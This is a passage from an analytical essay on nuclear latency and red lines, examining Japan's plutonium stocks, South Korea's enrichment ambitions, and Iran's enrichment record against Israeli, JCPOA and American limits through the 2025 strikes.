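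Under the agreement of September 1977, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel. It had to store the plutonium for the first two years instead of making it into new fuel. Spent fuel is a little under 1 percent plutonium, so 99 tonnes could yield several hundred kilograms, or dozens of significant quantities. The limit therefore had little to do with how much plutonium a weapon needs.

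The two governments soon loosened even that limit. They extended the deal to April 1981, and in January 1981 the United States allowed another 50 tonnes in return for Japan's promise to take no steps towards a second plant before June. A new agreement in 1988 gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for 30 years. Japan has since built most of a much larger plant at Rokkasho.

### Whether Japan's plutonium is a hedge

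Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes held in Japan, 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France (Cabinet Office of Japan, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). The domestic stock alone is more than 1,200 significant quantities. Of the nine countries that publish such figures under common guidelines, Japan is the only one without nuclear weapons that holds tonnes of separated plutonium at home.

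A stock this large is hard to measure precisely enough. The reprocessing plants' accounts for 2025 were off by 3.2 kg, less than 0.1 percent of the plutonium there. Measurement errors and powder stuck to equipment can cause such gaps. But a 1 percent discrepancy would be 38 kg, nearly five significant quantities.

Some evidence suggests that Japan has deliberately kept the option of building nuclear weapons. A Japanese foreign ministry planning paper from 1969 recommended that the country not possess nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical ability to make them. Shigeru Ishiba, who became prime minister in 2024, argued in 2011 that Japan's civil reactors amounted to a tacit deterrent. Japan has also separated far more plutonium than it uses. In 2025 its reactors used none, and the amount of plutonium in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes because a shipment of fuel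 arrived from France.

The rest of the evidence suggests that Japan accumulated plutonium for an energy programme that used less of it than planned. Japan expected to run breeder reactors, which would have needed large amounts of plutonium, but they never became commercial. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it also shut down the ordinary reactors that were supposed to burn some of the plutonium. More than three-quarters of the stock is in Europe, where Japan could not use it to build a weapon quickly. In 2018 Japan adopted a policy of reducing the stock, and the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* cites a Reuters report that American and Chinese pressure influenced the decision. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

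This looks more like a latent capability that a few politicians and planners have valued as an option than a programme designed to stop just short of a bomb. Evidence of warhead work would change that judgement, but none is public.

Levite and Dalton reported in July 2026 that Japan was reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, under which it does not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Abandoning the third would let the United States bring nuclear weapons into Japan, but the other two would still rule out a Japanese bomb.

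### Why Japan got what the others were refused

Capability can't explain the difference. Tokai could separate far more plutonium than anything Taiwan or South Korea had, and Japan got the loosest limit.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it had in the mid-1970s | A finished reprocessing plant | A deal to buy one | A reactor and a small laboratory |
| Evidence of weapons work | Little | A secret programme | Secret purchases and suspect research |
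| Cost to Washington of refusing | A rift with its most important Asian ally | Moderate | Low, and a Taiwanese bomb would have upset relations with China |
| What Washington did | Allowed reprocessing, with limits that it later relaxed | Blocked the plant | Stopped the work twice |

Judgements about intent partly explain why the United States treated Japan differently. The American experts who visited Taiwan's institute in 1977 found that its work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to electricity, and South Korea's President Park was secretly trying to build a bomb. Carter had no comparable evidence against Japan. In the argument over Tokai, though, he objected mainly to the spread of the technology itself, whatever a country's intent, and he gave way because a refusal would have damaged the alliance.

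Timing also helped Japan. Its plant was ready to run while South Korea was still buying one, and cancelling a purchase is easier than idling a finished national project. Once Washington had made an exception for Japan, South Korea could cite it as a precedent. But American officials also had a reason to turn South Korea down, since each further exception would make the next one harder to refuse. The Institute for Science and International Security still describes Japan as "usually exempt" from the rule it wants the United States to apply to other allies.

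The point at which an ally intervenes differs from state to state, so a government can't work out its own limit from what another country has been allowed. Even if each state sat exactly at its own limit, their capabilities would still be spread widely, and a researcher looking for clustering might conclude that the limits had no effect.

### What Washington has offered South Korea since 2025

The American position shifted after Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung met on 29 October 2025. Until then, Washington had refused South Korea's requests under a bipartisan policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. In a fact sheet issued that November, the United States approved the construction of nuclear-powered attack submarines and supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing.

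This did not amount to permission. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) quotes the requirement that the process be consistent with the existing cooperation agreement and American law. That agreement does not allow South Korea to reprocess spent fuel or to enrich uranium for military purposes. The ROK-US Policy Brief (2026) questions whether the two governments have the same path in mind.

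South Korea published its submarine plan on 26 May 2026. It intends to build the boats itself, launch the first in the mid-2030s and run them on low-enriched uranium. *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the country plans to produce the fuel domestically. But South Korea has no enrichment plant. Jun Bong-geun, a nuclear policy expert quoted by The Korea Times (2025), said its only realistic option was American fuel under a separate military agreement.

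The source of the fuel matters more to an enforcer than the submarines do. Low-enriched uranium can be enriched to just under 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and a state can take submarine fuel out of IAEA inspection. Submarines fuelled by the United States would add very little to South Korea's nuclear latency, while a South Korean enrichment plant would add a great deal.

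Little has happened since. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reports that Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations. Many South Korean politicians openly want latency as a route to the bomb, because of North Korea's weapons and doubts about American protection. Saying so weakens their government's case that enrichment is for reactor fuel. By November the fuel talks were at a standstill, according to 송 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper report *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다*. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress. 박 (2026), in another South Korean report, *‘팩트시트 이행’ 1년간 한발짝도 못 나가… 한·미 현안 동력 잃나*, expected this to make progress on fuel harder but to leave the American nuclear guarantee intact.

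South Korea has spent more than a decade lobbying to have its limit raised, and has neither crossed it nor quietly shifted its effort elsewhere. The simple models don't predict this response, which is possible when the enforcer is an ally with other things to bargain over. Some scholars argue that latency is itself useful in such bargaining.

### Whether Japan and South Korea would hold back anyway

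Japan and South Korea may have reasons for restraint unrelated to any point that would trigger intervention. American nuclear weapons already protect them. Both depend on trade, and South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from reactors that run on imported enriched uranium. Most people in Japan, where atomic bombs devastated two cities in 1945, have long opposed having nuclear weapons. If Japan doesn't want the bomb, we can't use its restraint to judge whether limits work.

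Around seven in ten South Koreans have told pollsters in recent years that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons, so public opinion can't explain why it hasn't built them. Support drops when pollsters mention sanctions or the departure of American troops, which suggests that fear of such penalties matters to voters as well as officials.

The effect of an ally's protection is harder to separate from that of enforcement, because a guarantee gives a state less reason to want a bomb, and the threat of losing it is also the punishment for building one. The dates help a little in telling the two apart. Park started his programme as American troops were leaving, and the Taiwanese official argued for weapons just as the United States was ending its treaty, which suggests that weaker protection made both countries want the bomb more. Yet Taiwan backed down in 1977 and 1978, while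 Washington was preparing to recognise Beijing, and South Korea gave up its French plant only months after the fall of Saigon had shaken Asian allies' confidence in American promises. Neither government can have felt especially safe at the time, so American pressure must have been much of the reason they backed down.

Japan offers no comparable episode, because the United States agreed to let it reprocess spent fuel before learning what it would do if refused. South Korea may provide the strongest test. If it gets an enrichment plant and enriches only as much uranium as its reactors and submarines need, the old American refusal was probably holding back an energy programme. A growing surplus of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent would be much harder to explain as part of an energy programme.

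## Iran and the published limits of 2012 to 2018

Washington negotiated its limits on allies mostly in private, but Iran's limits were public and numerical. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced how much medium-enriched uranium Iran could stockpile before Israel would act. In 2015 Iran accepted several more limits in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. IAEA inspectors measured the stocks and reported on them every quarter. If states stay just below limits they can see, Iran should have done so in these years.

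### The red line on the cartoon bomb

Iran, an NPT member, had been enriching uranium at Natanz since 2007 and had ignored UN Security Council demands to stop. In February 2010 it began enriching some of the uranium to 20 percent, which it said was for research-reactor fuel. The IAEA report attached to the Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012) describes credible information that Iran had run an organised programme of weapon-related work until the end of 2003 and might be continuing some of it.

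On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line near the top. The line marked the point at which Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one weapon after further enrichment. He expected Iran to get there by the following spring or summer. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012) explains that the percentages on the drawing, 70 and 90, were the shares of the enrichment work already done when uranium reaches 5 and 20 percent enrichment.

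Netanyahu gave no weight in kilograms, so others estimated one. BICOM, a British organisation that promotes Israel's case, put it at about 225 kg, and the Israeli journalist Ron Ben Yishai put it at 260 kg. Experts cited in The Forward's *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'* said 240 to 250 kg, which became the usual figure. All these weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

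Like other enforcers, Netanyahu chose to measure material, because enrichment plants were "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target".

The American limit was higher than Israel's, so Iran would reach Israel's first. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, infers from officials' statements that Barack Obama's administration would act only if Iran was acquiring a weapon, and would probably treat enrichment to 90 percent as a sign that it was.

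### How the stock stayed below the limit

Iran could shrink its stock without stopping production. From December 2011 a plant at Isfahan turned some of the 20 percent gas into uranium oxide, a powder used to make reactor fuel. Centrifuges can't enrich oxide, so only the gas counted towards the limit.

| IAEA report | 20 percent uranium produced in total (kg) | Left as gas, as reported (kg) | Left as gas, corrected (kg) |
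| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 | 117 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 | 149 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | about 196 | about 196 |

The correction is needed because the IAEA changed its accounting. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012) counted gas as converted once Iran had connected the cylinder to the conversion plant. By May 2013 the agency counted the material as gas until Iran had converted it.

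Iran made about 15 kg a month. If it had converted nothing after the speech, it would have had 240 kg of gas in about May 2013 and 250 kg in June, as Netanyahu had forecast. Instead it had 182 kg that May, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013). Over the next three months it produced another 48.5 kg, but its stock of gas grew by less than 4 kg. In November the stock was still about 45 to 55 kg below the limit, or about three months' production.

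### Compliance or circumvention

*The Thin Red Line* (Makovsky and Tudin, 2013) quotes a senior Israeli official who thought Iran had "internalized our red line". Other officials and analysts told Reuters in March 2013 that Iran was calibrating its stock to avoid an attack.

The dates support this only in part. Iran had begun converting gas nine months before the speech. Collina and Kimball (2012), in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*, found that the available stock had hardly changed since May of that year because Iran was turning so much of it into reactor fuel. According to the IAEA (2013), Iran stopped converting on 27 September, the day of the speech, and resumed on 2 December. Inspectors checked the plant's inventory on 29 September, which might explain a pause of a few days but not of nine weeks. Iran had converted about 9 kg a month before the speech, and it averaged about 10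 kg a month over the next 13 months, counting the pause. The limit therefore changed the overall pace very little. The flat stock of mid-2013 is the best evidence that Iran was watching the limit.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that Iran was getting around the limit. Makovsky and Tudin report his view that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas within a week, and might do so undetected if it had a secret centrifuge plant. They also cite his estimate that Iran had as much as 280 kg, not counting converted material. But 280 kg was Iran's total production up to February 2013, of which about 111 kg had gone for conversion, according to *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Collina and Davenport, 2013).

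In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, also said that Iran had crossed the line. Netanyahu replied that Iran had not yet crossed it but was "approaching it systematically", according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*.

Whether Yadlin was right depends on how much of the oxide Iran could have recovered. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann (2013), in *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*, say that reconversion would take weeks and could waste up to 60 percent of the material, and that inspectors would probably notice. With a 60 percent loss, the gas and recoverable oxide together came to about 210 kg in February 2013 and 260 kg in August; with a 30 percent loss, they came to about 245 kg in February. These figures are too high to the extent that Iran had already made the oxide into fuel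 plates, which are harder to convert back. So Iran was closer to having enough uranium for a bomb than its stock of gas suggested, though using the oxide would have given Israel some warning.

### What the limit left out

The limit covered a stock of uranium but not the centrifuges that could add to it. Iran had about 9,400 centrifuges of its basic type in the main plant at Natanz in August 2012. A year later it had 15,416, plus 1,008 of a more efficient model, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013). At Fordow, an underground plant, it had installed 2,710 centrifuges but was running only 696.

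Iran could have used its idle machines to reach the limit quickly. An Israeli official suggested to Reuters that Iran might stop at 230 to 240 kg and produce the last few kilograms between the inspectors' weekly visits. The 696 machines operating at Fordow made about 10 kg a month, so all 2,710 might have made about 9 kg a week.

Singh predicted much of this two weeks after the speech, in *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012). He wrote that Iran could raise or lower its stock by converting gas, or keep collecting low-enriched uranium while improving its centrifuges. He therefore wanted several limits, including ones on centrifuges and on any loss of inspectors' access.

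Iran may have added centrifuges simply because it was carrying on with work that the limit didn't cover, although the increase looks like displacement. It already planned to install about 25,000 at Natanz before Netanyahu set his limit, and most of the new ones were not yet enriching uranium.

The limit did not cover work on weapons either. In January 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military site where it suspected past explosives tests. Iran refused, demolished five nearby structures and scraped away earth over more than 25 hectares. Iran may have been destroying evidence of old work, but the demolition does not show that it was doing any new work.

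### Fuel, diplomacy and doubts about the threat

Iran said that it was converting the gas to fuel its research reactor in Tehran. In February 2013 the reactor's core held 33 fuel assemblies, and a standard Iranian assembly contained about 1.3 kg of uranium. By then Iran had made oxide containing 50 kg of uranium, enough for about 38 assemblies, but had delivered only five assemblies of uranium enriched to 20 percent. By November it had converted nearly as much gas again. The reactor's need for fuel explains this later conversion less well than the earlier conversion, although Iran's nuclear chief had spoken in 2011 of building four or five more research reactors.

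Diplomacy better explains the end of the period. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 and promised more openness about the programme. Between the August and November reports, Iran added only four basic centrifuges at Natanz, after adding more than 1,800 in the previous quarter. Netanyahu's limit hadn't changed, and it had never covered centrifuges.

On 24 November 2013, Iran and the six powers reached an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, and by November 2014 it had diluted or converted all its uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, according to Iran Watch (2014). Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". Allison (2013) replied in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?* that by Netanyahu's own measure he should have welcomed it.

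Iran also had reason to be unsure what Israel would do. General Martin Dempsey, the top American military officer, doubted that Israel could do lasting damage to Iran's sites. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, told Reuters that nobody would decide on war over a few kilograms and that "nobody knows what Israel's real 'red line' is." Gary Samore, who had advised Obama on proliferation, pointed out that even the Iranians didn't know how much 20 percent uranium they would need for a bomb, because they had never enriched any of it further. If Iran was responding to the threat, this uncertainty would explain why it left a margin of about a fifth even though inspectors could measure its stock to within a kilogram or so.

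### The limits of the 2015 agreement

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and the six powers concluded in July 2015, limited much more of the programme. From January 2016 Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, using no more than about 5,060 centrifuges. It could keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms, and up to 130 tonnes of heavy water. Some reactors need heavy water to run on natural uranium, and these reactors are well suited to making plutonium. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions, which could return if Iran broke the agreement.

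The negotiators chose the enrichment limits as a set so that breakout would take about a year. Iran therefore gained little by using its whole uranium allowance. The full 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

The IAEA's quarterly reports allow a comparison of the two stocks. In 2016 the agency confirmed that the uranium stock was below its limit but did not publish the amount.

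| Date | Enriched uranium (limit 203 kg) | Heavy water (limit 130 tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2016 | Below the limit | 130.9 tonnes (101 percent) |
| November 2016 | Below the limit | 130.1 tonnes (100 percent) |
| February 2017 | 102 kg (50 percent) | 124 tonnes (96 percent) |
| August 2017 | 88 kg (44 percent) | 111 tonnes (85 percent) |
| February 2018 | 110 kg (54 percent) | 118 tonnes (91 percent) |
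| August 2018 | 139 kg (69 percent) | 123 tonnes (95 percent) |
| February 2019 | 164 kg (81 percent) | 125 tonnes (96 percent) |
| May 2019 | 174 kg (86 percent) | 125 tonnes (96 percent) |

Iran's stock of heavy water stayed close to its limit of 130 tonnes. Iran kept producing heavy water and shipped the surplus abroad, including 32 tonnes to the United States in 2016, so the limit mainly restricted how much it could hold at once. Iran exceeded the limit twice, by less than a tonne each time, and nobody restored sanctions. The agreement's wording may have encouraged this. It gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to offer any surplus for export, and Iran maintained that making the offer was enough to comply.

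The clustering of Iran's heavy-water stock just below the limit probably had little to do with hedging. Iran had removed the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, so another tonne of heavy water brought the country no closer to a bomb. A stock can stay just under a limit because its owner has material to sell and nowhere else to store it.

The uranium stock is harder to interpret. It was close to the limit until early 2017, when the parties agreed to stop counting uranium stuck in the pipes of a plant at Isfahan. That roughly halved the recorded stock, so part of the 2017 margin came from a change in accounting. But Iran then rebuilt the stock slowly. In mid-2013, about 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz had made some 230 kg of low-enriched gas a month. At the same rate per centrifuge, 5,060 could have produced 300 kg in less than three months, yet Iran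 took more than two years to go from half the limit to 86 percent of it. Iran seems to have kept a wide margin when a breach would have had serious consequences and the extra uranium was worth little.

Iran enriched uranium up to the agreement's limit of 3.67 percent. But it had usually enriched to about 3.5 percent before, so this limit hardly restricted its ordinary production. The agreement left Iran less room than Netanyahu's limit had to shift its efforts to unrestricted work, because it covered centrifuges and research on new models as well as enriched uranium stocks. It did not cover missiles, which Iran went on testing, as it had for decades.

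In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran's uranium stock kept growing by about 4 kg a month, as it had before the withdrawal, and did not exceed the limit until July 2019. Under the simplest model, Iran would have crossed the limits at once, since it was being punished anyway. But it still had something to lose, because the other five powers had stayed in the agreement, the UN sanctions had not returned, and European governments were promising to find ways to keep trade going.

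## Iran from 60 percent enrichment to war, 2019 to 2026

Iran kept to the 2015 agreement for about a year after President Trump left it, then dropped the agreement's limits one at a time. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make about ten weapons if enriched further. It had not enriched any to 90 percent, and American and Israeli intelligence agencies believed that its leader had not ordered a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites anyway, and in February 2026 they began a second, much larger war.

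### Past the limits of 2015

In May 2019 Iran announced it would abandon its commitments in stages unless European governments made up for the American sanctions. In July its stock of enriched uranium passed the 203 kg limit, and it began enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.67. It resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuges. Iran could have reversed any of these steps, and none was worth a war by itself. Powell's analysis suggests that an enforcer will tolerate advances of this kind.

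The bigger steps came after attacks on the programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, which began in January 2021. In February, under the same law, Iran stopped applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost much of their access. In April sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and less than a week later Iran was enriching to 60 percent.

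In Schram's model, limited attacks like these cut a programme back. The sabotage broke centrifuges, but Iran responded by raising its enrichment level. It may have wanted to do so anyway, because it was negotiating over a return to the 2015 agreement and a higher level gave it more to concede.

### Four years at 60 percent

Iran then deliberately kept its enrichment level at 60 percent for more than four years. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* reports that in August 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said Iran had so far decided not to go higher. American officials' statements in 2012 had suggested that enrichment to 90 percent would probably trigger US intervention, so Iran had reason to stop short of it.

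The choice held back very little, since so little work remains between 60 percent and weapons grade. Stopping at a percentage also put no limit on the amount, and the amount grew. The IAEA's quarterly reports give the stock, which can be divided into significant quantities of 25 kg of uranium-235:

| Date | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Significant quantities | Average change per month since the previous row |
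| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg | 2.1 | |
| May 2023 | 114.1 kg | 2.7 | +9 kg |
| October 2023 | 128.3 kg | 3.1 | +3 kg |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 2.9 | −2 kg |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.4 | +7 kg |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.6 | +27 kg |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.8 | +42 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 | +36 kg |

The slower growth in mid-2023 was part of an informal understanding with Washington. Iran limited its output of 60 percent uranium and restrained the armed groups it supported from attacking American forces, while the United States stopped adding sanctions on Iranian oil. Iran sped up production again that November. Early in 2024 it diluted more 60 percent uranium than it made, so the stock shrank for the first time, but the dilution was too small to affect Iran's breakout time. Western officials had privately warned Iran that the size of the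 stock worried them, and Brewer thinks these warnings, along with stronger American attacks on Iran's allies, may explain the dilution.

In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found uranium particles enriched to almost 84 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA later said that the evidence was not inconsistent with this explanation. Iran had not stockpiled uranium at that level. But the particles showed how close its ordinary production could come to weapons grade, and in late 2023 Iran went back to linking its centrifuges in the way that had probably produced them.

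The last figure in the table is still the latest that anyone outside Iran has. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA dates its estimate of 440.9 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium to 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. Iran would have lost some of this in enriching the material further, leaving enough for roughly ten weapons. It could also have used the 60 percent material directly in a crude device.

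Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, says Iran was months from a first weapon. In INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), he estimates that it could have enriched its stock to 90 percent in under two weeks and had a basic nuclear capability a few months later. This made Iran a threshold state by Levite and Dalton's definition.

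### When Tehran treated its capability as an asset

Brewer, who worked on proliferation at the US National Security Council before moving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has studied how Iran tried to use this position between October 2023 and January 2025. He draws on IAEA data, public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. No record of the Iranian leaders' deliberations is public, so Brewer infers their thinking from their actions, and warns that they did not all think alike.

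Iran relied on three deterrents: its allied armed groups, its missiles and its ability to build a bomb. For the first six months after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, all three seemed to be working. Iran-backed groups attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times by early February 2024. The United States first retaliated after 19 attacks, and then chose minor targets.

The United States also persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA Board of Governors in November 2023 and March 2024. Western diplomats said the United States feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. When the November meeting ended without a formal censure, Iran immediately raised its output of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

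Iranian officials began to describe the capability as a deterrent in itself. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, was asked on television in January 2024 whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. He replied, "I think we have achieved such deterrence." A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

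Iran's nuclear capability probably explains only part of American restraint. President Joe Biden's administration was already trying to keep the war in Gaza from spreading, so it had a strong reason to hold back anyway. After a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and attacks on its forces there stopped within days. Brewer finds that Iranian officials took the earlier American restraint as proof that their strategy worked.

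In April 2024 Iran's implied threat to build a nuclear weapon became explicit. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus on 1 April, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the senior Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. In May Kharrazi said that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. Until then, Iranian officials had often threatened to expand the programme but had never threatened to build a weapon.

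Israel's reply on 19 April destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site but did not hit the site itself. An Iranian leader could easily have concluded that the threat had worked.

### When the capability became a liability

Over the next eight months Iran lost most of what protected the programme. In September 2024 Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran had counted on Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia, to retaliate for any attack on its nuclear sites. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel but did little damage. Israel responded on 26 October by destroying Iran's best air defences and much of its equipment for making missile fuel. An American official called Iran "essentially naked". In December the Assad government in Syria, Iran's only allied government in the region, fell.

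Brewer reads the change in Iran's behaviour as a sign of lost confidence. The danger was greater in October 2024 than in April, but officials made far fewer threats to build a bomb. The main exceptions were a statement by 39 of the 290 members of parliament and an anonymous remark in the Russian press. Eslami now stressed that leaving the NPT would be slow, requiring a vote in parliament and then 90 days' notice. Iran also supported a ceasefire in Gaza, played down the damage from Israel's October strikes and reopened talks with European governments.

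Iran's scientists did more work that would help to build a bomb, even as its leaders talked less about one. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian work in computer modelling, conventional explosives and metallurgy. American officials said the work was not a revived weapons programme but could "shrink the knowledge gap" if Iran ever started one. US intelligence had stated publicly for years that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but it dropped that statement in July 2024. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore ways of making a cruder device more quickly.

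This was at least partly displacement. Iran held steady the enrichment level, which inspectors could see, while it went ahead with work that they had no routine authority to check. Intelligence agencies saw that work anyway, so hiding it gave Iran little protection, and the discovery made Iran's diplomacy look like a way to gain time.

Brewer's account of a cautious Iran fits the country's speeches better than its uranium production. From December 2024, shortly after the IAEA Board censured it again, Iran increased its output of 60 percent enriched uranium several times over. By the spring of 2025 it was adding about one significant quantity a month, in full view of inspectors. Brewer argues that Iran was trying to build bargaining power and shorten its path to a bomb. If so, Iran kept using its capability as leverage after it had reason to see that capability as a danger, and an Israeli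 planner had no reason to give the quieter speeches more weight than the production figures.

### A test of Fuhrmann's conditions

The Iranian case bears on Matthew Fuhrmann's theory that a state can deter attack without having a bomb. For this to work, he argues, the state must be able to make fissile material, have a great deal at stake, and run a programme that is not unambiguously intended for weapons. Such a state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and then use it, or leave its enemy unsure whether it already has one.

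Brewer judges that Iran met all three conditions and should have succeeded. It could make the material, its government had reason by late 2024 to fear for its survival, and American and Israeli intelligence agencies both thought that Khamenei had not approved a weapon. Iran repeatedly made the first kind of threat, but Israel attacked anyway.

The third condition is the weak point in this test. In 2023, an observer could reasonably have doubted that Iran was working towards a weapon. After the modelling, the metallurgy and the interest in a crude device, that was much harder to doubt, even without an order from Khamenei. Brewer concedes that to a decision-maker the remaining ambiguity might have seemed "a distinction without a difference". A defender of Fuhrmann could therefore say that Iran broke the condition in 2024 and that deterrence then failed, as the theory predicts. But this defence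 makes the condition depend on what the enemy believes, which the state can't observe.

Iran's threat to build a bomb if Israel bombed its nuclear plants had another weakness, because the bombing would destroy much of what Iran needed to build one. A threat to fire missiles is different, because the missiles would survive an attack on an enrichment plant. Israel also had agents and intelligence sources deep inside Iran, so it could expect to detect and interrupt an attempt to build a bomb. Brewer thinks Israel may have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat. Apparently Israel was right, since Iran is not known to have begun building a weapon after June 2025.

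A further difficulty, according to the political scientist Tristan Volpe, is that states with very advanced programmes can convince others that they are able to build a bomb, but not that they will keep a promise not to. Iran was offering to negotiate in late 2024, but each advance in its programme led the United States to ask for tighter restrictions, which the Iranian government found harder to accept.

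### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences, and killed nuclear scientists and much of the senior military leadership. Netanyahu justified the attack by saying that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. He said Iran could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan.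 A ceasefire followed two days later.

Several limits had been proposed or implied over the years, and Iran's record against them is mixed:

| Possible trigger | Had Iran crossed it? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netanyahu's limit of 2012, one weapon's worth of 20 percent uranium | Yes, in the first half of 2022 | No strike on the plants for three years |
| Enrichment to 90 percent | No, apart from traces at 84 percent | |
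| A decision to build a weapon | No, according to American and Israeli intelligence | |
| Work relevant to a weapon | Yes, from about March 2024 | A strike on one suspected site that October, and on the whole programme after 15 months |
| Trump's 60-day deadline for a new agreement | Yes, on 12 June 2025 | Israel attacked the next day |

Only the 60-day deadline matches the date of the attack. Trump remarked on 13 June that it was day 61. But the deadline was for negotiations, and Iran could not have met it just by limiting its nuclear capability. It would have had to accept American terms, which by then included ending all enrichment on its own soil.

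### Why Iran was attacked when it was

One explanation is that Iran had come too close to a bomb. Its growing stock of enriched uranium gave Israel a reason to attack at some point, because a state with enough material for ten weapons can test one and still have an arsenal, while a state with enough for one can make only a single untested bomb. But the growth of the stock does not by itself explain the timing. Iran already had four significant quantities when Israel struck in October 2024, and Israel did not attack the enrichment plants then.

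Iran's weapon-related work gave Israel a stronger reason to attack, and Brewer calls it a key factor in Israel's decision. The work also weakened the argument for waiting. Waiting depends on the last steps to a weapon taking long enough for an enforcer to detect a decision to build one and respond, and Iran was shortening those steps. Still, the work had been under way for over a year, and the United States knew about it but did not think an attack was necessary.

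The biggest change between 2023 and 2025 was that attacking Iran became less dangerous for Israel. For years, fear of Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's missiles had helped to deter it. In the invented figures used above for North Korea, if the enforcer's yearly losses from war fall from 15 to 3 percent of the stakes, the chance of a bomb at which it attacks falls from 23 to 6 percent. A programme whose chance of producing a bomb stayed at 15 percent would therefore become a target without having advanced.

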